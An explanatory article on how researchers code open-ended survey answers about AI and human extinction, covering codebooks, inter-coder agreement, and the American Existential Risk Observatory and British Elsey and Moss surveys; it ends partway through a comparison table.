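# Coding open-ended survey answers about how AI could cause human extinction

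## Four questions about AI and extinction, and how written answers are coded

Researchers who study public opinion on AI and human extinction often give people a list of answers to choose from. Some let people answer in their own words, then sort the answers into categories, a step called coding, and count how many fall into each. Coding turns hundreds of short written answers into a few percentages, such as the share of adults who name AI as a possible cause of extinction. Those percentages depend on exactly what the researchers asked and the rules they used to sort the answers.

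Four questions about AI and extinction are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth, an invented school secretary, all four.

| Question | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|
| Cause question: what could cause human extinction? | "Nuclear war, another pandemic, AI." |
| Worry question: what worries you about AI? | "My daughter's an illustrator and her work has dried up. And the fake videos." |
| Reasons question: why do you agree or disagree that AI could cause extinction? | "Agree. We're building something cleverer than us and nobody is in charge of it." |
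| Mechanism question: how would AI do it? | "Somebody uses it to design a virus and it's everywhere before there's a vaccine." |

Ruth's beliefs are the same throughout. Her answer to the cause question shows that AI came to mind as one of three threats, but not what AI would do. She answers the worry question with lost work and fake videos, and a researcher who stopped there might conclude that she never thinks about extinction. Her answer to the reasons question gives grounds for believing in the danger but doesn't explain how anyone would die. Only the mechanism question asks for that explanation, and Ruth answers it with an engineered virus. The researcher could not have inferred this from her other answers, because her reasons suggest a machine acting by itself, while her mechanism starts with a person misusing one.

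People sometimes volunteer a mechanism, but when they don't, that is only weak evidence that they had none in mind. In *‘Please explain your response’*, a guide to analysing short written explanations, Dewitt, Liefgreen and colleagues (2025) point out that people typically write a sentence or two, including what seems most important and leaving out what seems obvious. Researchers can therefore usually assume that people had the thoughts they mention, but learn much less from what they leave out.

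The Existential Risk Observatory, which has surveyed Americans' awareness of extinction risk from AI since 2022, uses the cause question, which asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) put nearly the same question to about 1,500 adults in Great Britain. In both surveys, "AI" alone is a complete answer. The published work closest to the reasons question is *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, from Rethink Priorities, the think tank where Elsey and Moss work. Researchers coded the explanations of people who disagreed with a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Of those who disagreed, 36% mentioned that other priorities were more important. A person can hold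 that view and still believe that AI might end humanity.

### Open-ended and closed questions

People answer an open-ended question in their own words and a closed question by choosing from a list. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* treats the choice between the two as one of the most significant decisions in designing a survey.

An open-ended question suits a researcher who wants to know which risks people think of unprompted. With no list to choose from, respondents can't pick a risk they have only just learned about, and they may give answers that no one on the research team expected. A closed question suits a researcher who wants to know what people think of a particular risk once it is mentioned, or who needs answers that are quick to collect and easy to compare across countries and years. Experiments with both versions of a question have found that the options offered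 can change the result, sometimes by a wide margin.

Researchers often run a small open-ended pilot first, then turn the most common answers into the options of a closed question. Question order also matters within a single questionnaire. According to Pew Research Center, people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention the ideas in them when they reach an open-ended one. For example, a closed question about autonomous weapons could lead more people to mention them in a later open-ended answer.

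Open-ended questions are expensive. Rethink Priorities left the cause question out of its large Pulse survey because of the time and money it would have taken, and Elsey and Moss ran it separately on a smaller sample. Open-ended questions also take effort to answer, and many respondents skip them. Leaving a question blank while completing others is called item nonresponse. On Pew's online panel of Americans, it averages between 1% and 2% for closed questions and around 18% for open-ended ones.

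That average covers a wide range of nonresponse rates. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* compared 92 open-ended questions. Only 3% of Democrats and Democratic leaners declined to name their preferred candidate for the party's 2020 presidential nomination, but 52% of respondents left the answer blank when asked what further measures would do a lot to reduce inequality between Black and white Americans. Of the features examined, the mental effort a question required was most strongly related to whether people skipped it. By that standard, the cause question is probably fairly easy, since people can answer it with three nouns. The mechanism question seems much harder, because it asks for a chain of events that many people have never had reason to think through.

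When some people leave a question blank, readers need to know the base of a percentage, which is the group it is a share of. If 1,000 people see the mechanism question, 180 leave it blank, and 246 of the other 820 name a mechanism, that is 30% of those who wrote something and just under 25% of those asked. Sometimes the base is far smaller than the whole sample. The 36% who put other priorities first were a share of the people who disagreed with the statement. Only 26% of the public disagreed in Rethink Priorities' earlier polling, so that 36% amounts to roughly 9% of the public.

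### From written answers to percentages

Coding usually starts with reading the answers. According to Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data*, teams may draft their categories from a random 10% to 25% of the answers or from the full set. Each category is a code, a label such as "loss of control" or "engineered disease" that a coder can assign to an answer. Codes drawn from the answers stay close to what people wrote. Researchers can also set codes in advance, from theory or earlier surveys, which makes comparison with earlier work easier but risks forcing unexpected answers into categories that don't fit them. Many teams combine the two approaches. Elsey and Moss built their list from a pilot of the same question, previous research on extinction risks and the responses themselves.

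The team then writes a codebook, which lists the codes and the rules for assigning them. A good codebook states what each code includes and excludes, with examples. The rules matter most for borderline answers. In the British survey, nuclear war and nuclear radiation belong under nuclear weapons, but accidents at nuclear power plants do not. "Diseases" counts as a pandemic, but "cancer" does not. In the American survey, the Existential Risk Observatory counts "robots" and "computers" as AI, but not "technology". Elsey and Moss's AI code for the British survey covers robots, AI and artificial intelligence but doesn't list computers, and they have a separate code for technology in general. The answer "computers" therefore counts as AI in the American survey but might well not in the British one.

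A codebook must also specify how many codes an answer can receive. If each answer gets only one code, the coder must file "a rogue AI starts a nuclear war" under either AI or nuclear war, and the shares across all codes add up to 100%. If an answer can get multiple codes, this one counts under both, and the shares can add up to more than 100%. (In a survey that collects three causes from each person, the shares of people naming each cause add up to more than 100% even if every cause gets a single code.) The choice matters for research on how AI would cause extinction, because this answer names both an agent and a weapon, and a single code records only one of them.

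The breadth of the codes can change which cause ranks first. Elsey and Moss estimate that 42% of British adults would name nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, behind the 58% who would name climate change. When they combined the weapons code with a separate code for war and mass violence in general, the estimate rose to 75%. That put war ahead of climate change, which reached only 65% even when combined with pollution and other environmental problems. Narrow codes preserve detail but can leave only a handful of people in each. For short written explanations, Dewitt and colleagues recommend about five main codes, plus one for everything unclassified.

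Once the rules are fixed, a coder codes every answer, including those from the drafting stage, which may still have codes from an earlier version of the scheme. Dewitt and colleagues expect this to take about half an hour per hundred answers. They advise coders to file an answer as unclassified if they cannot decide within about ten seconds, on the grounds that doubtful cases only add noise to the main codes. This is sensible for most purposes, but a study that counts vague answers needs a separate rule for those that contain no mechanism. Otherwise, a vague account of extinction would be in the same category as an off-topic remark. Some teams now have software code the answers first and then check its work by hand, as Elsey and Moss did.

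A second person then codes some of the answers, typically 10% to 30%, without seeing the first coder's decisions. Conry-Murray and colleagues insist that answers the coders discussed during training should not count towards the measure of their agreement. Afterwards the coders resolve their disagreements by discussing them, deferring to an expert or bringing in a third person.

The last step is to publish the shares, ideally with the base of each percentage and the codebook. Researchers often leave the codebook out. Conry-Murray and colleagues went through 956 articles in four psychology journals and found 200 in which people had coded open-ended material. Only 72 of these came with a codebook, and only 46 with one that was detailed enough. Surveys about AI seem to have a similar problem. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers with public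 surveys on AI and found that they were inconsistently transparent in reporting their work. *How to Improve Coding for Open-Ended Survey Data*, a chapter based on the American National Election Studies, acknowledges that any coding loses some information. Researchers can decide which information to lose, and readers need the codebook to see what they decided.

### Measuring agreement between coders

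Suppose that two coders each read the same 200 answers to the mechanism question and judge, independently, whether each answer names a mechanism.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| First coder: no | 20 | 110 | 130 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

They agree on 170 answers out of 200, so the observed agreement is 0.85. This figure alone can make the coding look more reliable than it is. Bland, in *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa*, gives the example of an observer who answers "no" every time. This observer would reach 80% agreement with a colleague who answers "no" in 80% of cases, without looking at any of them.

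Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from the totals in the table. The first coder says "yes" to 70 of the 200 answers, a proportion of 0.35, and the second to 80, or 0.40. If their judgments were unrelated, both would say "yes" to 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14 of the answers and both would say "no" to 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.39, so chance agreement is 0.53. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.32 / 0.47, which is about 0.68. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, so these coders are about two thirds of the way between the two.

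Published standards differ on whether 0.68 is good enough. It is "substantial" on one of the two scales that Bland reproduces and "good" on the other. McHugh (2012), writing for health researchers in *Interrater reliability*, calls anything from 0.60 to 0.79 "moderate". Conry-Murray and colleagues say that researchers often set a threshold of 0.70, which 0.68 would miss. The estimate is also uncertain. Bland's formula for the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79 for these 200 answers, which extends well below and well above that threshold.

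A kappa of 0.68 provides some assurance that the coders were not guessing and that the codebook was clear enough for two people to apply it in broadly the same way. But the published percentage also depends on how the team settles the 30 disagreements, which doesn't affect kappa. The first coder found a mechanism in 35% of the answers and the second in 40%. The published share is 30% if the team counts only the answers that both coders marked "yes", and 45% if one "yes" is enough.

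Kappa also depends on how common the code is. If the coders still disagree on 30 answers but mechanisms are rare, so that both say "yes" to only 10 answers and both say "no" to 160, observed agreement is still 0.85, but chance agreement rises to 0.78 and kappa drops to about 0.32. Conry-Murray and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. Two reasonably good coders agreed on about 82% of cases, both for common codes and for rare ones, but kappa fell from 0.67 when the two categories were equally frequent to 0.42 when one of them made up 90% of the cases. In surveys where fewer than one person in ten mentions AI, a low kappa for the AI code may be due more to the code's rarity than to the coders, so it makes sense to report raw agreement as well.

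Blank answers, by contrast, raise kappa. Adding 100 blanks to the original 200 answers, with both coders marking every blank as "no mechanism", raises kappa from 0.68 to about 0.73, past the usual threshold of 0.70, even though the coders' judgments of the original answers haven't changed. Conry-Murray and colleagues therefore suggest removing missing answers before calculating agreement. They also suggest reporting every test, because a team that tries several pairs of coders and publishes only the best result can reach 0.70 by luck.

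These precautions don't help if the coding rule itself is bad. A codebook might, for example, count any answer containing "robots", "weapons" or "takeover" as naming a mechanism. Two careful coders would agree almost every time, and kappa would be close to 1. But they would count "robots take over", which doesn't say how anyone would die, and leave out "it poisons the water supply", which does. Conry-Murray and colleagues describe this kind of coding as reliable but not valid, and recommend comparing each coder with a subject expert. That comparison also has limits, because for most judgments of meaning there is "no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments", as Cohen put it in a remark quoted by McHugh. If researchers publish the answers with the codebook, readers can at least check whether the rule picks out the answers it is meant to.

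## The repeated American survey that counts who names AI unprompted

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans the cause question five times since December 2022, having them rank their three events from most to least probable. Each survey, or wave, has about 300 participants. The Observatory recruits them through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in studies, and accepts only adults who live in the United States and speak fluent English.

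The Observatory's codebook has, in effect, a single code. A respondent who lists AI or something similar in any of the three places, whatever the rank, counts as "aware" of existential risk from AI, and everyone else as "unaware". The rule is quick to apply but sometimes gives odd results. Because "computers" qualifies and "technology" does not, "computers crash and the food runs out" would count as awareness of AI risk, while "technology we can't control" would not.

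Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, announced the fourth result in *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). In a follow-up written after the summer of 2026, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, he dated the fourth wave to December 2025 and reported a fifth wave. The table gives all five results, with margins and probabilities calculated assuming 300 people per wave.

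| Wave | Share naming AI | People out of 300 | 95% margin of error | Change from previous wave | Probability of a change this large by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | 21 | ±2.9 points | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 36 | ±3.7 points | +5 points | 4% |
| April 2024 | 15% | 45 | ±4.0 points | +3 points | 28% |
| December 2025 | 24% | 72 | ±4.8 points | +9 points | 0.5% |
| Later in 2026 | 34% | 102 | ±5.4 points | +10 points | 0.7% |

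### Sampling error

A different 300 people would have given a slightly different result. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share naming AI and n is the number of people asked. This is about 3 percentage points either way at 7% and about 5 points at 24%. The 3-point margin is proportionally larger, since the 7% in the first wave is compatible with a true share of 4% or 10%.

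The rise from 15% to 24% is larger than chance would normally produce. If nothing had changed between the two waves, the best estimate of the common rate would be 117 people out of 600, or 19.5%, and the difference between two samples of 300 would have a standard error of √(0.195 × 0.805 × 2/300), or about 3.2 points. The actual difference of 9 points is 2.8 times the standard error, and chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 200 comparisons. The size of the rise is much less certain, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 15 points.

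The rise from 12% to 15%, by contrast, could easily be due to chance. The rise from 7% to 12% probably isn't, and the evidence for it is slightly stronger than it looks in the table, because those two waves had about 350 participants each. The Observatory described that rise, from 6.9% to 12.3% before rounding, as growth of 178%, but 12.3 is 178% of 6.9, so the growth was 78%.

Barten also suggests that the curve is steepening, while acknowledging that there are few data points. The share rose by less than half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by at least 0.8 points a month after that. But both rates depend on the December 2025 result. If that result was a few points too low by chance, the earlier rise would look too slow and the later one too fast. Allowing for this, the difference between the two rates is less than one and a half standard errors, whether the last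 gap was nine months or twelve. The five waves are good evidence that the share is rising, but not yet that the rise is accelerating.

### Who answers, and how carefully

These margins assume a random sample of Americans, but people join Prolific by choice, and the Observatory does not weight its results to match the population. In a comment on Barten's *Paper Summary* (2023), which describes an earlier Observatory study, Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's participants are "quite liberal and quite educated". By Wildeford's figures, 74% of them voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump in 2020, compared with about 52% of all Americans who voted for either candidate.

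This matters only if Biden and Trump voters name AI at different rates. If, hypothetically, 28% of Biden voters and 12% of Trump voters named it, a sample with Prolific's mix of voters would give 24%, and one with the national mix would give about 20%. Recruiting more people from the same panel wouldn't close that gap.

Results from Britain suggest that the share of people who name AI can depend heavily on the method. *Polls and surveys*, a list compiled by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, reports that the Observatory found 19% awareness in the UK. Rethink Priorities, using a larger and weighted sample, estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI in 2024. Differences in timing, wording and coding rules might explain the ten-point gap, which is too large to be sampling error in a survey of 300.

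The trend is more reliable than the share in any single wave. If Prolific's participants are always more likely than other Americans to name AI, the share will be too high in every wave, but it will still rise when awareness does. The comparison between waves fails only if the panel itself changes, which is possible because people who do online studies for money may have become familiar with AI faster than everyone else.

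Careless answers are another source of error. Barten concedes that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers are clearly inconsistent. He doesn't consider either the 24% or the 34% very meaningful by itself, though the titles of both posts present the figure as a share of the American public. Random typing lowers the share naming AI, while joke answers such as "robots" raise it. Jokes would have distorted the early waves most. If two in every hundred respondents wrote "robots" as a joke, their answers would make up more than a quarter of a 7% result but only about a seventeenth of a 34% result.

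Even a careful answer may not measure awareness. Commenters on the 24% post pointed out that people can know about the risk from AI and still think three other threats are more likely, and that two people who both list AI may have very different views of how likely it is. Barten agrees with both points but doubts they matter much, arguing that most people find extinction almost absurd and very few have three other serious extinction concerns.

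That reply is only partly convincing. People don't need to be seriously concerned about asteroids to write "asteroid" in an empty space, and Rethink Priorities found that its British respondents overwhelmingly listed three causes when asked for three. AI therefore has to compete with other causes for a place on the list, so its share could rise because fewer people think of pandemics than in 2022, even if nobody has become more worried about AI. The complete lists from each wave would show whether this has happened, and Barten offers the data on request. People can also leave AI off the list and still worry about it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the subject directly and found that 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

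Barten still prefers the list to asking for the probability of extinction from AI, because many people give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they don't see AI as an existential risk. The two methods have usually shown similar trends, which is some evidence that the rise does not come only from competition for the three places on the list.

The Observatory has an interest in the result, so it would help if it published the answers. Its media work aims to raise public awareness of existential risk from AI, and Barten cited the 15% figure when describing that work and why it was needed. This is no reason to think the coding is biased. If the answers were published, an outsider could check the coding of 300 lists in an afternoon, because the rule is so simple.

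### Asking again after a news item

The first two figures in the series are by-products of experiments on media coverage. In the earlier one, Alexia Georgiadis of the Observatory asked American and Dutch adults the cause question, showed them an article or video about the dangers of AI, and then asked the question again. The experiment used ten items, each shown to a separate group of 50 people. Seven were in English, including a CNN video titled "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race" and a *Washington Post* opinion piece on human extinction as the worst case. The other three were Dutch newspaper articles.

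Georgiadis counted an item as effective for a participant who named AI only afterwards, or who ranked AI higher than before. On average, items were effective for 40% of participants, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item. If all the items were equally effective, the highest and lowest rates among ten groups of 50 would typically differ by about 21 points by chance. The actual difference was 38 points, which suggests that some items had more effect than others.

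Most of the 40% must have been people who had not named AI at first. Only about 7% of the American and 11% of the Dutch participants, or roughly 8% overall, named it before seeing an item, so only they could have moved it up their list. At least 32% of all participants therefore added it. A single article or video produced about the same share of unprompted mentions as the Observatory found among Americans in 2026 without showing them anything.

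This jump is weak evidence of a change in belief. Someone who has just watched a video about AI ending the human race will recall AI easily, and may also guess that the researchers hope to see it on the list. Before this item, the questionnaire also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, and some participants might have added AI to their second list after reading that question alone. A comparison group that read an unrelated article between the two sets of questions would have shown how many.

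Georgiadis also recorded participants who moved AI down the list, or dropped it, as showing no effect, so the 40% is not a net change.

The probability question is better evidence of belief because it names AI both times, so participants do not have to recall it. The average estimate rose from 13.5% before the item to 20.3% after it. A third of the participants may have raised their estimates by 20 points, or nearly everyone may have raised theirs a little. Some may have been going along with what they had just read or watched. Georgiadis did not test how long the effects lasted. Barten's summary cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but asking the same 500 people again a month later would have been a more direct test.

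The Observatory repeated the design in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven items. It also asked about a six-month pause in training models more capable than OpenAI's GPT-4, the subject of *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*. On the cause question, *The Economist* had the largest effect, at 52%, and two Fox News items had the smallest, at around 30%. The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets were more persuasive. But seven groups of 50 would typically spread over about 19 points by chance, so the 22-point spread could easily be due to chance. Average concern about AI, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, depending on the item.

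### An association without a mechanism

The Observatory designed its question to find out how many people connect AI with human extinction without being led to do so, and the count measures only that association. Four invented answers show how little it depends on the mechanism:

| Answer | Counts as naming AI? | Gives a mechanism? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | Yes | No |
| "Robots take over" | Yes | No |
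| "AI sets off the nuclear missiles" | Yes | Yes |
| "Nuclear war" | No | Yes, but with no mention of AI |

A respondent who wrote "nuclear war" may have been picturing a war started by an AI system, but the coder can't tell. The question asks for events, and nuclear war is one, but a one-word answer of "AI" names a technology and leaves out the event.

The share naming AI could therefore rise from 7% to 34% without any increase in the number of people who have a pathway in mind. It could also stay the same while the pathways people had in mind changed completely, for example from armed robots to engineered viruses. The Observatory could count the stored answers that include a mechanism, but this would give only a minimum, since it never asked anyone to name a mechanism.

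## The British survey that sorted every named cause of extinction

Elsey and Moss sorted every answer in their British survey, whether or not it mentioned AI. Their results therefore show which causes people named more often than AI, and readers can use the codebook to work out what the AI figure leaves out. The Observatory's rule only separates people who name AI from everyone else, so its series doesn't show what the others named.

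### Who answered and what they named

Like the Observatory, Elsey and Moss recruited through Prolific. They ran the survey between 31 July and 2 August 2024 and paid 30 pence for about two minutes' work. They didn't reveal the subject until people had opened the questionnaire, so that those with a special interest in extinction would be no more likely to take part. Of the 1,496 people who started, they excluded four who failed an attention check, 35 who lived in Northern Ireland, and five who wrote nonsense more than once or wrote nothing, which left 1,452. They asked respondents for three things "most likely to lead to the extinction of humanity in the next 100 years", with a space for each.

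Unlike the Observatory, Elsey and Moss weighted their results. They used raking, which adjusts how much each respondent counts, one characteristic at a time, until the sample matches the population on age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 general election. Weighting by vote corrects for the kind of political imbalance that Wildeford warned about in Prolific's American panel. Raking can't correct for differences that these characteristics don't capture, such as how much time people spend online.

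| Cause | Estimated share of British adults who would name it |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Cosmic events, such as asteroids and solar flares | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

For a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error on the AI figure would be about plus or minus 1.5 points, and weighting widens it. AI and natural disasters could therefore easily swap places in another sample, but both figures are far from the one for cosmic events. The 9% for AI is about half of the 17% that the polling company YouGov found in 2023 by offering AI as one option on a list. The 9% figure is also more than two years old and would probably be higher now, judging by the American series and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

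### The rules at the edges of the codes

The codebook has 18 codes for causes of extinction, one for nonsense and one for everything else. Several definitions specify which of two similar codes to use. "World War Three" goes under war and mass violence, because the nuclear code requires a mention of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction. "Fossil fuels" counts as climate change, but running out of them does not. Rising sea levels also count as climate change, but drought goes under famine and hurricanes under natural disasters, and "weather" alone is too vague to count as climate change.

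A disease counts as a man-made pandemic only if the respondent attributes it to human experimentation or bioterrorism. An answer of just "COVID" counts as an ordinary pandemic, even if the respondent believes the virus escaped from a laboratory. Similarly, an answer about technology counts as AI only if it mentions AI or robots.

These rules are easy to apply consistently because they go by what people wrote. But many people who write "World War Three" presumably imagine nuclear weapons, and some who write "technology" mean AI, yet the coder puts these answers under broader codes. The shares for nuclear weapons, man-made pandemics and AI are therefore closer to minimums than to best estimates of how many people had those causes in mind.

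Nonsense answers, such as random typing, have their own code. Respondents who gave one nonsense answer stayed in the survey, and their other two answers counted as usual. A second nonsense answer led to exclusion. Only five people, about a third of one percent of the sample, were excluded for nonsense or blank answers, so this rule cannot have affected the results much. It also doesn't catch joke answers, which look like real ones.

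"Don't know" and "nothing will" are more of a problem, because the codebook has no code for them. They would presumably fall under "other", along with causes too unusual for their own code. Readers therefore can't tell from the published categories how many people had no cause in mind, or rejected the idea that humanity could die out within a century.

### Two passes by a language model and one by a person

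The 1,452 people had three spaces each, so they could give up to 4,356 answers. Dewitt and colleagues expect coding to take half an hour per hundred answers, which would be about 22 hours for one person, though answers of one or two words should go faster. Elsey and Moss used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, for the first round of work.

The model chose a category for each distinct answer and rated how well the answer fitted. In a second pass, it was given the answer with the chosen category and its definition, and judged whether the choice was appropriate. Elsey and Moss then sorted the answers by category and by these ratings, and a human coder went through the sorted list and confirmed or changed each category.

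This arrangement gives identically worded answers the same starting code and lets the person checking see similar answers side by side, with the doubtful ones grouped together. But the model classifies each answer without what the same respondent wrote in the other two spaces. If someone wrote "AI" in the first space and "it launches the missiles" in the second, the model would have to classify the second answer without the first, which shows what "it" refers to.

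The second pass is a weaker check than a second coder would be, because the same model reviewed its own decision and the human coder saw that decision before making the final one. Nobody coded the answers independently, so there is no kappa. Elsey and Moss describe the model's categories as very good, but they considered the manual check necessary because they had not formally measured the model's accuracy. This probably doesn't matter for answers such as "asteroid" and "nuclear war", but it could for answers that mention more than one thing.

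### Answers that fit more than one code

The four invented answers below all describe, or might describe, a route from AI to extinction.

| Answer | Codes whose definitions it fits | Counts as AI? |
|---|---|---|
| "AI starts a nuclear war" | AI; nuclear weapons | Depends on the coder |
| "A lab virus designed by a computer" | Man-made pandemics | Probably not |
| "An AI makes a virus and releases it" | AI; pandemics; perhaps man-made pandemics | Depends on the coder |
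| "Technology gets out of hand" | General technology | No |

The answer "AI starts a nuclear war" fits both definitions because it mentions AI and refers to nuclear war. The codebook has rules for choosing between nuclear war and war in general, and between AI and technology in general, but none for choosing between AI and nuclear weapons. The model's second pass wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would confirm whichever of the two codes the model had chosen. The answer would then appear among the well-fitting ones, which the human coder has least reason to question.

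The computer-designed virus loses its connection with AI for a different reason. The word "lab" suggests human experimentation, and the AI code doesn't list computers, so a strict coder would put the answer under man-made pandemics without hesitation. If an AI system makes the virus by itself, even the pandemic code becomes doubtful, because its definition refers to experiments by humans.

The rule makes "Technology gets out of hand" easy to code as general technology, but the person may well have been thinking of AI. Coding it as AI would be no safer, since the person may have meant gene editing or new weapons.

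When each answer gets only one code, the link between AI and the weapon is lost whichever code is used, and the AI count may also miss a mention. Suppose one in twenty of the people who named nuclear weapons had written that AI would start the war, without naming AI in another space, and all of these answers were coded under nuclear weapons. The AI count would then leave out about 2% of adults, and the true figure would be 11% instead of 9%.

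The actual loss is probably smaller, because people with three spaces to fill in a two-minute survey are likely to write a word or two in each. But this means most chains disappear before coding begins, when someone who imagines AI launching missiles writes "nuclear war". A respondent who writes "AI" in one space and "nuclear war" in another gets both codes, whether that person meant two separate dangers or thought one would cause the other.

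Allowing several codes per answer would at least keep both mentions. *Multi-label classification of open-ended questions with BERT* (2023) tested software for this kind of coding on 17,584 responses to a German survey, with 55 possible labels. A prediction counted as correct only if every label was right. By that standard, coding "AI starts a nuclear war" as nuclear war alone would be as wrong as coding it as an asteroid strike. The average number of labels per answer was low even in that survey, which fits the guess that few people write out a chain of events. Two codes still wouldn't record which event caused the other, so researchers would need a codebook that keeps the order of events.

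### What the merged codes reveal

No more than about 4% of adults named both war in general and nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, which also shows how people understood the question. The merged share for the two was 75%. Since 42% named weapons of mass destruction, the other 33% must have named only war in general. The total for war in general can't be much above 37%, the share for pandemics, which came third among the single codes.

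That overlap is very small. If the two answers were independent, about 15% of people would have named both (0.42 × 0.35), and the merged share would have been about 62%, below the 65% for climate change and other environmental problems combined. Elsey and Moss suggest that people who wrote "nuclear war" saw no need to add "war", and that people who wrote "war" assumed it included nuclear war. They found the same pattern for climate change and the environment.

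If respondents treated war and nuclear war as a single cause, the merged figure better shows what Britons most often expect to end humanity. The separate figures are more useful for studying mechanisms, because a nuclear war could kill people in ways that a conventional war could not.

A similar merger could move AI up the list. If as few as 2% of adults named technology in general but not AI, a code combining the two would reach 11% and overtake natural disasters. Whether the combined code would be a better measure of concern about AI depends on what people mean by "technology", which a one-word answer doesn't reveal.

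### How three spaces make causes compete

Of the 1,452 respondents, 1,302 named exactly three causes, so most would have had to drop one to add AI.

This competition can create patterns that have nothing to do with what people believe. Suppose there are only six possible causes, all equally popular, and everyone picks three at random. Half of all respondents will name AI. Those who name nuclear war have two spaces left for the other five causes, so 40% of them will name AI. Those who don't name nuclear war have three spaces for the same five causes, so 60% of them will. The whole difference comes from the number of spaces, but a researcher might conclude that fear of nuclear war makes people less worried about AI.

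To allow for this, Elsey and Moss shuffled the answers 1,000 times, without changing how many people named each cause or how many causes each person named, and compared the real combinations with the shuffled ones. They also applied a statistical transformation to the answers of the 1,302 people who had named exactly three causes. Apart from the overlapping codes for war and for the environment, few associations appeared in both analyses. People who named nuclear weapons were somewhat more likely to name cosmic events, and people who named pandemics were less likely to name overpopulation. Elsey and Moss warn against reading much into either association.

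Competition among causes also complicates comparisons between groups. Older people were less likely to name climate change. The estimated effect is small for a five-year age difference, but a 20-year difference would lower a share of 58% to about 51%. That would leave the older group with seven more spaces per hundred people for other causes, and some might go to AI even if both groups were equally worried about it.

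Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to be the most likely to name AI, although the party's manifesto didn't raise concerns about it. Elsey and Moss have no firm explanation but suggest that the limit of three causes may be responsible. Reform voters were much less likely to name climate change and somewhat less likely to name pandemics, leaving many of them room for a less obvious cause. This is plausible but can't easily be the whole explanation, because people who hadn't voted were also especially unlikely to name climate change, yet they named AI less often than Reform voters did. Asking people to rate the danger from each cause separately would help to settle the question, because rating one cause highly wouldn't stop them from rating another highly too.

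Offering more spaces can also raise the share for AI. A person who has only two causes in mind may search for a third to fill the box. In *The influence of answer box format on response behavior*, Keusch (2014) tested a similar effect by asking members of an online panel to name all the brands they could think of. In three experiments, on insurance companies, airlines and car tyres, some people saw one large box and others saw ten small ones. In two of the three, people with ten boxes named more brands, including more that come to mind less easily. For many Britons in 2024, AI was probably a cause of extinction that came to mind less easily. Its share would almost certainly have been below 9% with a single space, and might have been well above 9% with ten.

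### Asking Americans which causes they had in mind

When people rank a complete list of causes, they can't leave one out for lack of space. In the first of several studies in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 185 Americans in July 2022 to rank specific extinction risks from most to least likely. In March 2024, they asked another 251 Americans about extinction in general and how much they had thought about various possible causes while answering. The researchers supplied the causes in both studies. They also asked 143 Chinese people how bad and how likely extinction would be, but not what would cause it.

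Neither measure gives a share of people with AI in mind that can be compared with the British 9%. In a ranking, everyone has to place AI somewhere, including people who had never connected it with extinction. The question about what people had been thinking comes closer, but it relies on them recalling their thoughts just after the list has reminded them of AI. Asking them to write down what they had pictured, before showing them any causes, would have avoided this problem.

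The answers show that people make assumptions about how extinction would happen even when a question names no cause. Most participants assumed a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. They were about equally divided on whether it would be sudden or gradual. Two people who give the same probability of extinction may therefore be judging very different events.

In two experiments in early 2023, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely human extinction was this century, in a question that gave nuclear war, an asteroid impact, advanced AI and an engineered pandemic as examples. In one experiment, the median estimate among people with no training in weighing risks was 12%, compared with 5% in both American surveys that gave no examples. The examples may have raised the estimate by reminding people of dangers they would otherwise have overlooked. But the surveys also differed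 in their dates, participants and wording, so the comparison is only weak evidence of this. Coleman and colleagues recommend testing the effect directly by asking some people how likely extinction is in general and others how likely it is from a single cause.

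## What changes when pollsters supply the list of causes

Elsey and Moss estimate that 9% of British adults would name AI unprompted as a likely cause of extinction. In a YouGov poll a year earlier, 17% picked it from a list of causes. For climate change, the figure was lower with the list, at 38% compared with 58% unprompted.

Much of the difference comes from how many answers people gave. Elsey and Moss provided three spaces, and nearly everyone filled all three. YouGov (2023) let people choose up to three causes, but the published shares add up to only about two choices per person. When people give fewer answers, the average cause gets a lower share. Dividing each cause's figure by the number of answers per person gives that cause's share of all answers.

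| Cause | Named it, 2024 | Picked it, 2023 | Share of all causes named | Share of all picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% | 14.0% | 27.5% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
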